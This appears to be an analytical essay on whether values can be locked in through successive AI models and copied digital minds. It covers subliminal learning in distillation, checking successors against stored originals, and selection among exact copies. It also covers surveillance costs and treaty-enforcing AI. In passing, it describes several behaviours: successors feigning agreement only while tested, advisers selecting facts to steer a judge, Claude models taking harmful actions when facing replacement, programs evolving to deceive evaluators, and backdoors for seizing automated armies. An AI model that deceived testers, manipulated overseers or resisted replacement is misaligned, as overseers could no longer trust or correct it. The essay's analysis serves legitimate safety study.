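Nobody can check a successor system by comparing its file with the original's, because engineers train it anew and the two files differ almost everywhere. AI developers already replace their models regularly. To pass on the intended values, they write descriptions of how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's Model Spec, and train each new model to behave that way using examples and scores for its answers. Even if the text of a description stays exactly the same, each model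 learns its own interpretation of it during training.

Developers also use *distillation*, in which a new model, the student, learns from the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Distillation can transmit more than the developers intend. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

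Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method and repeat it with various animals. For instance, they tell the teacher model that it loves wolves and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, train the student model on 10,000 of the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt.

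Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains a small addition to the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after retraining all the weights of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M.

For successor systems, the most important question is whether the effect crosses between different models. Tang and colleagues compared each student with similar students whose teachers had no special preference. When Pythia teachers and students came from the same model, 97% of the students favoured their teacher's preferred animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different random starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the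 figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between two model families with different designs, they were 14% and 2.5 points. These shares are well above chance.

Other researchers disagree about whether preferences cross between families at all:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.
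- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, the Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of its answers, down from 2.0%.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A teacher trained to count letters improved a student from the same base model through answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

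Transfer between different models was much more consistent when Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairs, even though the researchers had screened out text that mentioned the animal. Much of the preference seems to have passed through the probabilities for animal names, because removing those names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect.

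An original with a hidden bias against foreigners could therefore pass it on to its successor even if engineers deleted every case involving a foreigner. Tests of the original might not reveal how much of the bias it would pass on. Tang and colleagues used differently arranged documents to give teachers preferences of about equal strength, but the teachers passed those preferences on to very different degrees.

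Subliminal learning is also too unreliable to preserve values on purpose. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquired a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that tests with a teacher that loves owls cannot show whether the student has acquired the love or just the idea of owls. In a court, a similar test could not distinguish a successor that upholds the right to a lawyer from one that only mentions lawyers often.

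### What an old original can certify

At least one developer, Anthropic, has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). According to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, the promise covers every publicly released model and any with significant internal use, and lasts at least as long as the company does, though few companies last a century. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* says that Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The preserved weights could serve as stored originals, but the commitment does not include using them to check later models.

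If a stored original had the job of checking its successor, it could certify that the two agreed on questions the original understood. Suppose both decide the same 10,000 cases, drawn at random from a court's ordinary work, and never differ. Their keepers can then be 95% confident that the two would disagree on fewer than about three ordinary cases in 10,000. The keepers would learn nothing about cases too difficult for the original, which are the reason for building a successor. A successor that recognised the test might also agree only until the test ended.

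Finnveden and colleagues describe this limit when discussing surveillance of other people's AI systems. A loyal AI system might not understand the intentions behind a much more capable system's actions, or their consequences. They conclude that a dominant institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI technology, possibly by banning anything better. The same limit applies to an institution's own successors, which it cannot ban if it needs them.

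Each generation could check the next, so that no mind had to check one far more capable than itself. But small changes could then accumulate, as they do when each person copies the previous person's copy of a drawing. If each replacement has a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed change, the chance of completing 100 replacements without one is about 37%. The keepers could reduce this risk by also comparing every new generation with the first, on all the questions the first can still follow.

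Another option is to keep the original as the final judge and use its successors only as advisers. The original can check whether they predict its rulings correctly. However, it would depend on them to explain a world it no longer understood. An adviser that could predict its rulings could also choose which facts to present to get the ruling it wanted. Giving several copies of the original different summaries would help only if the advisers who wrote them did not share an aim.

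Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders might accept an AI system that mostly shared their values, because it would never have to make another imperfect handover. That argument works only if the institution can do without further upgrades.

### Whether the checks wrong the minds

All these methods would be terrible to use on a person. The keepers would erase years of a judge's memories at every reset, place it in false emergencies to test its loyalty, and start a thousand copies for one vote, then shut them down. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds. They add that the welfare of AI systems might also matter morally, which raises the question of whether such an institution would be a moral catastrophe.

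They leave that question open, but reply that what harms a very different mind may differ greatly from what harms a person, so designers might be able to build AI systems that these methods would not hurt. They also want to know whether unscrupulous people could build stable institutions, and the harm would not deter such people.

The second reply is enough to defend the claim that the methods are feasible. The first reply is weaker because designers would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded, and a mind trained to say that it does not mind being reset would say so whether or not it was true. The first reply would also be hard to extend to an emulated human brain, which would presumably care about its memories as much as the original person did.

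Anthropic treats the welfare of its models as an open question and describes its commitments to preserve their weights partly as a precaution in case that welfare matters. The essay *Model weight preservation* calls the commitments a good precedent but says that keeping a file probably does little for the model itself. Anthropic also made them because, in its tests, some Claude models facing replacement by a newer version took harmful actions when they had no other way to object. An institution that relies on resets and replacement would want minds that accept both, because otherwise its checks could give the minds a motive to deceive the checkers.

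The moral objection also affects which values could last. Founders who cared about the welfare of digital minds might refuse to erase the minds' memories or deceive them in tests. These founders would then have fewer ways to detect and undo drift than founders who did not care.

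## Selection among agents that copy themselves exactly

A lineage of digital minds can keep its values perfectly and still lose almost everything to a rival that grows faster. Storing, checking and resetting minds does not prevent this, and the resources this takes could make it more likely. Premise 3 is that competition does not replace minds that hold the founders' values with minds that hold different values.

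### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, the American geneticist George Price worked out how to split any change in a population's average into two parts. One part arises because some members leave more offspring than others, and the other because offspring differ from their parents. For a population made up of several types, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The symbols have the following meanings:

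- z_i is the value of some trait in type i. For example, z could be 1 for minds that uphold a constitution and 0 for all others.
- w_i is the fitness of type i, the number of members that each present member contributes to the next period, including itself if it survives.
- z̄ and w̄ are the averages of z and w over the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in z̄ from one period to the next.
- Δz_i is the average trait among the offspring of type i, minus z_i.
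- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. If q_i is type i's share of the population, it is the sum of q_i(w_i − w̄)(z_i − z̄) over all types.
- E(wΔz) is the sum of q_iw_iΔz_i over all types.

The first term on the right, the covariance term, is positive when types with a high z leave more offspring. The second, the transmission term, measures how much z changes between parent and offspring.

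Suppose that half the monasteries in an order are strict (z = 0) and half are lax (z = 1). Over a century, each strict house leaves one house and each lax house leaves 1.5 on average, so w̄ is 1.25. The covariance is 0.125, so the first term is 0.125/1.25 = 0.1. If every new house copies its parent exactly, the lax share rises from 50% to 60%. If a fifth of the houses descended from lax ones turn strict, the transmission term is −0.12. Poor copying then outweighs selection, and the lax share falls from 50% to 48%.

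Exact copying would remove that brake. It sets the transmission term to zero and leaves the covariance term as it was, so any type that grows faster keeps its whole advantage. If the trait is fitness itself, the equation then becomes a version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄,

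where Var(w) is the variance of fitness across the population. A variance is never negative, so average fitness keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types is left.

Copying errors can also protect types that tolerate them. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris gives a formula for it. Suppose fitness depends on two measurements, and one type can multiply by 1.11 per generation, but only if both are almost exactly right. Another type multiplies by at most 1.10 but tolerates deviations ten times as large. If a typical copying error is a tenth of the first type's tolerance, that type grows by only 0.4% per generation in the long run, while the second grows by 8.9%. With exact copying the first type wins, so exact copying favours finely tuned designs that would lose out if errors were common.

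Exact copying also reduces the supply of new types, because copying errors no longer create any. A population that descends from a single file has no variation for selection to act on, so its covariance term is zero too.

These statements hold if z describes the file's contents. The transmission term may not be zero if z describes the values that running minds act on, because it then includes value drift while they work and any value changes introduced by redesigning their successors.

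### Yudkowsky's reply to Metzger

The computer scientist Perry Metzger predicted that natural selection would never end. He compared getting rid of it to "trying to get rid of gravitation", because limited resources and competing actors who pass on their characteristics always produce selection pressure. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this leaves out the most important question, which is how much pressure. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he notes that a mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading to a whole population, and needs an average of 768 generations to do it in the case he considers. He lists what it takes for selection to build up complex adaptations:

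- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the two
- accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent births, so that new members make up a significant part of the population
- many repetitions with all these conditions in place

A 2011 rerun of the essay includes a summary that adds one more condition, continuing sources of new variation.

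Companies compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but they don't pass on their traits accurately. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive cannot be copied to run a spin-off. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their ancestors, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. Digital minds could be copied exactly, so the same executive could run both the parent company and the spin-off.

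Yudkowsky's other example, a self-replicating nanodevice, is closer to a digital mind. The Foresight Institute suggested encrypting such a device's building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole text after decryption. Each device would pass on an exact copy of the encrypted original, so a mistake in building one device would not reach its descendants. The devices would meet the condition of accurate inheritance perfectly but have almost no variation to inherit.

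Yudkowsky admits that an error might spread without altering the instructions. For example, a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom might build another arm with the same fault. But he doubts such an error would help much. He imagines one that lets a device copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The visible universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even devices of one atom each would use them all after 266 doublings, in about three days. By then, the faster type's share of the population would have grown by about 0.0002% of its original size.

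In the comments on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, one reader argued that an encrypted device would have to keep decrypting its instructions and could not adapt to pathogens or a changing environment. The reader expected these disadvantages to eventually lead people to build devices that do evolve. Another asked why a simple checksum would not be enough. The suggested answer was that a device with a damaged checksum routine might still work and pass on its errors, whereas a device with a damaged decryption routine could not read its instructions.

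### When one round of selection is enough

Another reply under the essay, apparently by Bostrom, accepts that complex adaptations may need all these conditions but points out that selection can matter without producing such adaptations. Suppose nanodevices keep replicating until a separate circuit stops them, and a single error produces one whose offspring lack a working circuit. Those offspring could multiply until they covered the Earth. They would be no more complex than the original devices, and selection would have acted only once.

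Both are right, because they address different outcomes. Picking one type out of a hundred takes less than seven bits of information, whereas specifying a mind takes an enormous number. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a few rounds of selection to invent a new moral code. But choosing among twenty existing ideologies takes only 4.3 bits, and global value lock-in concerns this kind of choice. A small group that nobody took seriously may have held the winning code from the start.

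Consider two lineages of digital minds that never make a copying error and never drift. One upholds its founders' constitution and grows by 10% a year. The other cares only about expansion, grows by 11% and starts with 1% of the total. The ratio between them changes by a factor of 1.11/1.10 each year, so the faster lineage reaches half of the total after

ln(99)/ln(1.11/1.10) ≈ 508 years.

Suppose two lineages of minds copy themselves exactly, and one starts with 1% of the population but grows slightly faster. It reaches half the population after 508 years and 99% after another 508. By the Price equation, its share rises by 0.009 percentage points in the first year, which observers might overlook, and by 0.23 points a year when the two lineages are equal in size. The transmission term is zero throughout because every copy is exact. Inspectors could check every mind in both lineages against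 its stored original and never find a discrepancy.

The example assumes that resources do not run out. Growth of 10% a year for 508 years would make the constitutional lineage about 10²¹ times as large, which is impossible on Earth. If the total could grow only a thousandfold, the lineages would reach the limit after about 72 years, when the faster one would have just 1.9% of the total. Its share would stay at 1.9% unless it could take resources from the other lineage. Yudkowsky makes this point about nanodevices, arguing that limited resources do not drive evolution unless a substantial part of the population keeps dying and making room.

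However, even slow replacement can have a large effect over a million years. Suppose that the total number of machines has stopped growing, that 1% of them wear out each year, and that the more expansionist lineage fills 1% more of the vacant places than its proportional share. That lineage would grow from 1% of all machines to half in about 46,000 years. The shares would stay fixed only if each lineage replaced its own machines and could stop the other from taking their places.

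An advantage also has to last. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* gives the example of the gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease. People with two copies become ill, but a single copy protects against malaria, so the variant helps where malaria is common and harms elsewhere. If the advantage in the two-lineage example went to a random lineage each year, the expansionist lineage would have only about a one in three chance of reaching half of the total within 258,000 years.

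### How competition could erode values

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition might eliminate what people care about while minds and machines keep getting more complex. In the first, emulated humans buy skills from specialised modules. They outsource arithmetic, then language, and finally the management of their own lives. More efficient competitors gradually displace emulations that insist on doing everything themselves. The result could be a rich and technically advanced society in which no one is conscious.

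In the second, conscious workers survive, but only those who work without pause at dull tasks. Humour, friendship, art and play disappear because they no longer help anyone to compete. Bostrom considers whether such pastimes might survive as signals of quality, like a peacock's tail, but is sceptical.

The first scenario depends on minds replacing parts of themselves, so a lineage that copied itself exactly would avoid it but might be displaced. The second scenario requires no modification. Suppose that one emulation in a million enjoys nothing but work, and that its copies earn enough to double their number every week, while the other emulations double theirs every two weeks. Copies of that emulation would make up half the population after about forty weeks.

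Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double within days because a copied mind does not need a childhood. No economy could keep up. Even if the emulations spread through space at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of time, while their numbers could grow exponentially. Unless society limited copying, average income would fall until minds could no longer afford to copy themselves often. He argues that humans have escaped this so far because economies have grown faster than populations. People take a long time to grow up, and most do not want as many children as they could have.

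He says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads to either scenario by default. He mainly wants to weaken the assumption that evolution brings progress. If competition does lead to either scenario, he thinks a singleton would have to change which kinds of minds can multiply.

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies similar reasoning to space. If colonists at the edge of an expanding civilisation differ in how quickly they move on and how many expeditions they send, the next stretch of frontier will belong mainly to those who reach it first, whatever most colonists want. Hanson uses this selection effect to predict how frontier colonists would behave without knowing their original preferences. They might burn up vast resources for a tiny gain in speed. According to the reply to Yudkowsky, this too can happen through one-step selection, because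 a very rare type of colonist could come to dominate the frontier without becoming any more complex.

### Patient agents

Carl Shulman, later a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, responded to Hanson's argument in 2012. He argued that a civilisation that wanted to fill the stars with happy people would expand hardly any slower than one that only wanted to spread as fast as possible, because it could expand at nearly full speed first and pursue its other aims afterwards.

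A civilisation's probes would already have to carry vast amounts of data, including star maps and factory designs. Adding instructions to create happy lives at the end might increase the data by a billionth, and the travel time by perhaps a trillionth. By the time a rival's probes had covered ten billion light years, the probes with these instructions would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the delays caused by chance. Over infinite distances, even that difference would decide the outcome, but the race is finite because the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies out of reach.

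Exact copying makes this plan much more credible, because error correction can keep the probes from losing the order to stop expanding. An early objection to Shulman was that the plan takes great foresight and self-control. He replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

A more serious objection is that the colonists may never be able to stop competing. If attackers can seize a settled star, its owners have to keep spending on defence after the frontier has passed. Shulman thought that the distances between stars would help the owners, and that they could at least use up their resources quickly. This reply is weaker on Earth, where rivals live side by side and have no final galaxy to race towards. Minds that always postponed the pursuit of their values would behave like minds that cared only about power, even though their files contained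 better values.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, quotes at length a more general version of the argument by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. Christiano argues that anyone who cares about the future, whatever they want from it, has reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people, for example, will try to stop rivals from taking it over before starting to make people happy. Success in competition then depends on how well agents plan, and little on what they ultimately want, so evolution need not reward selfishness and eliminate kindness, as many people assume it will.

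In Christiano's view, natural selection favours patience. Investors who spend less now end up with more wealth, and parents who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. In the two-lineage example, suppose the constitutional lineage could also grow by 11% but grows more slowly because it spends money on public courts. If it saved that money, the two lineages would keep their shares of 99% and 1% as long as both kept saving.

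Tomasik finds it plausible that altruism could survive in this way, but doubts that patience would help it win. A selfish person who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to plan ahead as an altruist does. Corporations and wealthy people are also strategic, and he does not see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. Much of today's altruism comes from evolved emotions rather than long-term plans, so he expects competition to remove it. Altruists would probably remain a minority.

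If patient agents do compete equally well regardless of what they want, selection among them is neutral, and any values they start with can last. But this protects only values that can be acted on later. A founder who wants many people to live happily in the distant future can save for it, but one who wants every prisoner to have a fair trial this year can't wait, because postponing this year's trials means giving up on that goal.

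### Where new variants come from

Exact copying prevents errors from producing new types of agent, but designers can still produce them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies will select for AI systems that pursue their own interests at people's expense. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* notes that his argument rests on three conditions: new systems retain features of old ones, systems vary, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expects variation because many developers will build AI agents for different purposes. Developers can also retain features without exact copying, by reusing old designs or training new systems to imitate old ones.

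Exact copies would satisfy the first condition better than animals do. Whether they satisfy the second depends on how many different minds people build. Selection would have little variation to act on if everyone ran copies of a single judge, and a great deal if fifty different judges competed in a market. However, if those fifty had different designs but were trained to hold the same values, they might vary greatly in speed and cost but hardly at all in their values.

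*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* argues that selection would operate even inside a single AI system that ruled the world. Such a system would have to replace worn-out hardware and learn from new situations. Its parts would store different information, and some of that information would help the parts that held it to survive or multiply. According to the essay, anyone who denies that evolution would occur must assume that none of an enormous number of variants ever had the slightest advantage.

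That shows only that some selection would occur, which is the same weakness Yudkowsky found in Metzger's argument. A variant has to spread before anyone corrects it. If the system compares its copies every day and restores the majority version, a variant that gains 1% a day disappears long before it becomes the majority. But the essay is right that learning supplies variants that copying does not. Comparing stored files would miss variants in memories, hardware or any other part that the system deliberately allows to change.

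Designers also introduce much larger changes than random errors do. Yudkowsky says that companies get their complex features from human intelligence, because people can propose a detailed plan all at once. The market then adds a few bits of information when some companies go bankrupt. If digital minds improve in the same way, their values will depend mainly on what designers choose, and selection will affect those values mostly by determining which designers stay in business.

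Harris models what happens when AI systems design their own successors. Each program proposes new programs, and people decide how much computing power each one receives, which determines its fitness. Designs can change radically in one step, and the process never returns to an earlier design. Average fitness need not rise, because a program might keep designing successors worse than itself, and its lineage could shrink towards zero.

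The result changes if every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that will only ever make exact copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then approaches the highest level any design can reach, and locked copies come to make up almost the whole population.

The winning copies need not come from the founders' design. In one of Harris's examples, the nth design has a fitness of n/(n + 1), so each is slightly better than the one before, and each leaves a line of exact copies. Over 100 generations, the size of a line from the twentieth design relative to one from the tenth increases by a factor of about 105. Later designs then displace both, and no line of exact copies keeps its share, even though nearly every mind is eventually an exact copier.

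If fitness has no upper limit, a new design can have so many offspring that they far outnumber all the locked copies made before it. Locked copies still make up at least a share η of each new generation, but nearly all of them may be copies of the latest design, even if many of that design's other offspring fail. Exact copying is then common in the population but gives no long-term protection to anything that was copied.

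Harris also considers programs that people reward partly for seeming useful. If deceiving the evaluators adds to a program's fitness, the population becomes both more capable and better at deceiving as it evolves. He suggests that objective tests would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the tests. An institution that chose its judges by how loyal they appeared could similarly select for feigned loyalty.

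The model is purely mathematical, and Harris calls it extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances or respond to rivals, and they cannot combine parts of different designs. It therefore leaves out much of what patient and strategic agents would do to protect themselves. Without such efforts, what exact copying can achieve in the model depends on whether better designs keep appearing.

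Hanson and the anthropologist Jerome Barkow also disagreed on that question in a 2014 Cato Unbound exchange about the nature of advanced aliens. Hanson doubted that the environment in which a species first evolved would still shape it after a further million or billion years of progress. Barkow replied that time alone changes nothing. Selection tends to preserve a design that works very well, and sharks have existed for 450 million years. But digital minds would face competitors that engineers had designed to beat them, rather than the products of random mutation that sharks face.

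### What it costs to keep a value

The two sides disagree more about whether holding particular values slows a lineage's growth than about the mathematics. Over long periods, even a tiny slowdown is enough for a rival to overtake it. The following table keeps the constitutional lineage's growth at 10% and varies the growth of its rival, which again starts with 1% of the total.

| Rival's annual growth | Years until the rival has half | Years until the rival has 99% |
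|---|---|---|
| 11% | 508 | 1,016 |
| 10.1% | 5,060 | 10,100 |
| 10.01% | 50,500 | 101,000 |
| 10.001% | 505,000 | 1,010,000 |

Nothing can grow this fast for so long, so the table is best read as showing how relative shares would change if the rival kept a steady advantage by other means. Even a steady disadvantage of a thousandth of a percentage point would seriously threaten a lineage that has to last a million years.

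Some values have almost no effect on growth. A lineage can revere one founder instead of another, or plan for a different use of distant galaxies, without growing more slowly. Storing the values safely also takes too few resources to matter much. Rules about present conduct are more likely to slow growth. A state that refuses to bomb cities, gives its digital workers time off or holds long public trials may fall behind one that does not. Such rules can also bring advantages, for example if skilled workers prefer to live there, so they don't necessarily slow growth. But for the rules to last, their advantages and disadvantages would have to balance almost exactly for a very long time, or the founders would need some way to stop faster rivals from displacing their lineage.

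Refusing to be modified can slow a lineage's growth more than its values do. Suppose two lineages start out growing at 10% a year, but one accepts new designs that raise its growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point every decade. If that lineage starts with 1% of the total, it reaches half after about 320 years, and by then it is growing at more than 13%. Its values may well have changed along the way, since each new design might interpret them differently. Neither lineage's founders would then have got what they wanted, because competition would have displaced the unmodified lineage and changed the other's values through repeated redesign.

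The severity of this dilemma depends on what has to stay the same. A lineage that copies the whole mind exactly also keeps its old skills, speed and mistakes. If engineers could hold a separate statement of the lineage's values fixed and improve everything else, the lineage could keep pace with its rivals with little sacrifice, as Shulman's probes do. But a more capable mind would still have to interpret that statement as the founders intended.

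## Institutions run by copied agents

An institution that can enforce limits on its rivals does not have to outgrow them. According to premise 4, institutions run by copied minds can enforce whatever their founders set them up to enforce. Copying would remove several weaknesses that have brought down human governments. But it would also give great power to whoever controls the stored file and make mistakes in the founders' rules harder to escape.

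### Succession and defection

A government of copied minds doesn't need successors for members lost to accident or assassination, because its operators can restart any of them from a backup. Succession becomes a problem again when the operators want to replace a judge with a better one, but they can choose the date and test the candidate first.

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish coups, which a state's own army or officials launch or allow, from rebellions that succeed despite their resistance. Loyal AI systems in every essential post would prevent coups, and a large enough advantage in power would prevent rebellions. If Sandberg is right that most dictators lose power to people around them, preventing coups matters more. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), even a dictator now depends on supporters who can abandon him, but one with automated soldiers and officials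 would not.

Supporters who can refuse an order also protect the public. Suppose a president orders 100 commanders to close parliament by force, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If they are copies of one mind that respond identically, the chance is 95%. The founders could build a mind that always refuses such orders, but if they made a mistake in building it, they would have no protection.

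Automation could also make some coups easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over an automated army, including backdoors, hidden instructions from insiders and cyberattacks. The plotters could be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the army, or the government itself. A cyberattack is especially attractive to an enemy because it can let the attacker control the weapons, not just disable them. The founders therefore face less risk from mass disloyalty among soldiers and more from a few people with access to the right files.

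### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. These members would accept deletion when a fresh copy could do more for the group.

Some people might accept deletion because they believe they would survive as a copy. In a survey cited by Shulman, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for the reason a soldier accepts death in battle, especially if other copies could carry on their projects.

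The economic gains could be large. An employer could save a worker's state when it is most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and use the best of them as the template for the next generation.

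An institution run by copied agents can easily reset them often if they accept being deleted. Shulman says copies of one tested file could therefore staff a loyal army, bureaucracy and police force, which could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism might treat it like the deletions it carries out every day, because it could replace its members as soon as it had built new hardware.

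In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson notes that evolution and human organisations both produce closely shared values mainly on small scales, such as in a single brain or a work team, and much less in a species or a nation. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Their values may also diverge as parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

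Hanson also expects a group that keeps returning to one saved mind to innovate less. Copies that learn different jobs may acquire skills that nobody can merge back into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He concludes that copying might make closely coordinated groups somewhat larger, but gives no reason to expect them to span a civilisation.

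In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) develops this view in a detailed forecast of an economy of emulations. All copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust one another more than identical twins do. Copies that he calls "spurs", which exist for at most a working day, do most of the work. They cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from the work. Emulations regard the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, not as a death.

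However, Hanson expects favouritism within clans to become a serious problem for firms and cities, and he expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate firm and city politics. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he compares this with the industrial economy, which had to weaken family clans so that people could change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. A court could have the same problem if its judges and inspectors were copies of one person. An inspector might forgive a judge's abuses because the inspector would have felt the same temptation.

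Hanson's objections apply more strongly to a whole society of copies than to a few institutions. A car industry that never learned anything new would soon fail, but a court or an inspectorate can give up some innovation to make its decisions uniform. Property and contracts also need enforcers, and shared values matter most among these enforcers because no higher authority makes them keep their own promises.

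### The price of watching everyone

Shulman suggests that a state could run one loyal copy for every other resident. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI system to watch each person constantly, though they think a dominant institution would need far less. They estimate the cost from the price of renting eight Nvidia A100 chips, about $10 an hour in 2022. Together, the chips could do 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain.

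At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The table applies both rates from 2022 onward.

| Year | Price per hour | Cost per year of watching eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 | $700 trillion |
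| 2026 | $1 to $5 | $70 trillion to $340 trillion |
| 2036 | $0.003 to $0.80 | $0.2 trillion to $57 trillion |

The prices after 2022 are extrapolations, and a chip shortage could keep actual rents higher. Even at the faster rate, constant human-level surveillance would cost more than half of the world's output in 2026. At the slower rate, it would cost around $10 trillion a year in 2046. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that surveillance would take only a small fraction of productive capacity in a future where AI has made the world much richer and computing much cheaper.

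Cheaper methods might be enough. A small program could watch for signs of danger and call in a more capable mind only when it found some. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution may only have to stop others from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it does not control. But the cost could be higher than the table shows, because the institution would have to watch other people's AI systems too. If there were 100 such systems for every person and each needed its own watcher, the cost would be about 100 times as high.

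Copies could make surveillance less intrusive. Hanson suggests that short-lived police copies could study private information and report only the crimes they found. If a suspect's diary contained no evidence of a crime, its contents would stay private. But someone would have to check that the police copies reported nothing else, and that their superiors had not quietly widened the definition of a crime.

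### Enforcers that rivals build together

Two states might both be safer without a certain weapon and still fail to agree on a ban, because each expects the other to break it after gaining an advantage. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could overcome this by jointly designing AI systems to represent a compromise between their interests, and giving those systems the military power to enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls such third-party enforcers "treaty bots". It also describes a version without a third party, in which each state verifiably restricts its own automated forces so that they cannot break the treaty.

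In Shulman's design, each side contributes copies from its own lineage to a joint inspection team, so rivals do not have to trust a single shared mind. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and every member has an independent way to raise the alarm. All messages to the outside are public and too short to hide coded secrets. The team regularly returns to its saved state, so it cannot accumulate military secrets about the country it inspects.

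This arrangement is better suited to detecting violations than to punishing them. A single member can safely be allowed to raise an alarm, since others can then investigate. But if a single member could order an attack, a faulty or disloyal copy could start a war. If every member had to agree, the offender's copy could block any punishment. Excluding the accused state's copy would remove that veto, but it would also let the other members invent a violation.

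The enforcer must be able to defeat the strongest signatory, or that signatory may ignore it, but then the signatories have created something close to a dominant institution. Building the limits into each state's own forces avoids the need for a separate army, but a state could secretly build a second force without those limits.

### What each party must verify

Before handing power to a joint enforcer, each party would want to know that the file it had inspected was the one running. The parties could publish the file's hash, but a dishonest machine could report the right hash while running something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for states to check which models, data and code their rivals are using:

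- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of computing, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think that each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own. But in July 2025 they judged that states could probably still get around the chip features and monitoring devices. For example, inspectors would have to check that a finished chip matched its published design, and the supplier might be working for the other side. The methods that depend on people need much less preparation.

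Those methods work because people sometimes refuse to keep their government's secrets. A ministry staffed by loyal copies would have no whistleblowers, so rivals would find the government's promises harder to trust unless it let them inspect the copies directly.

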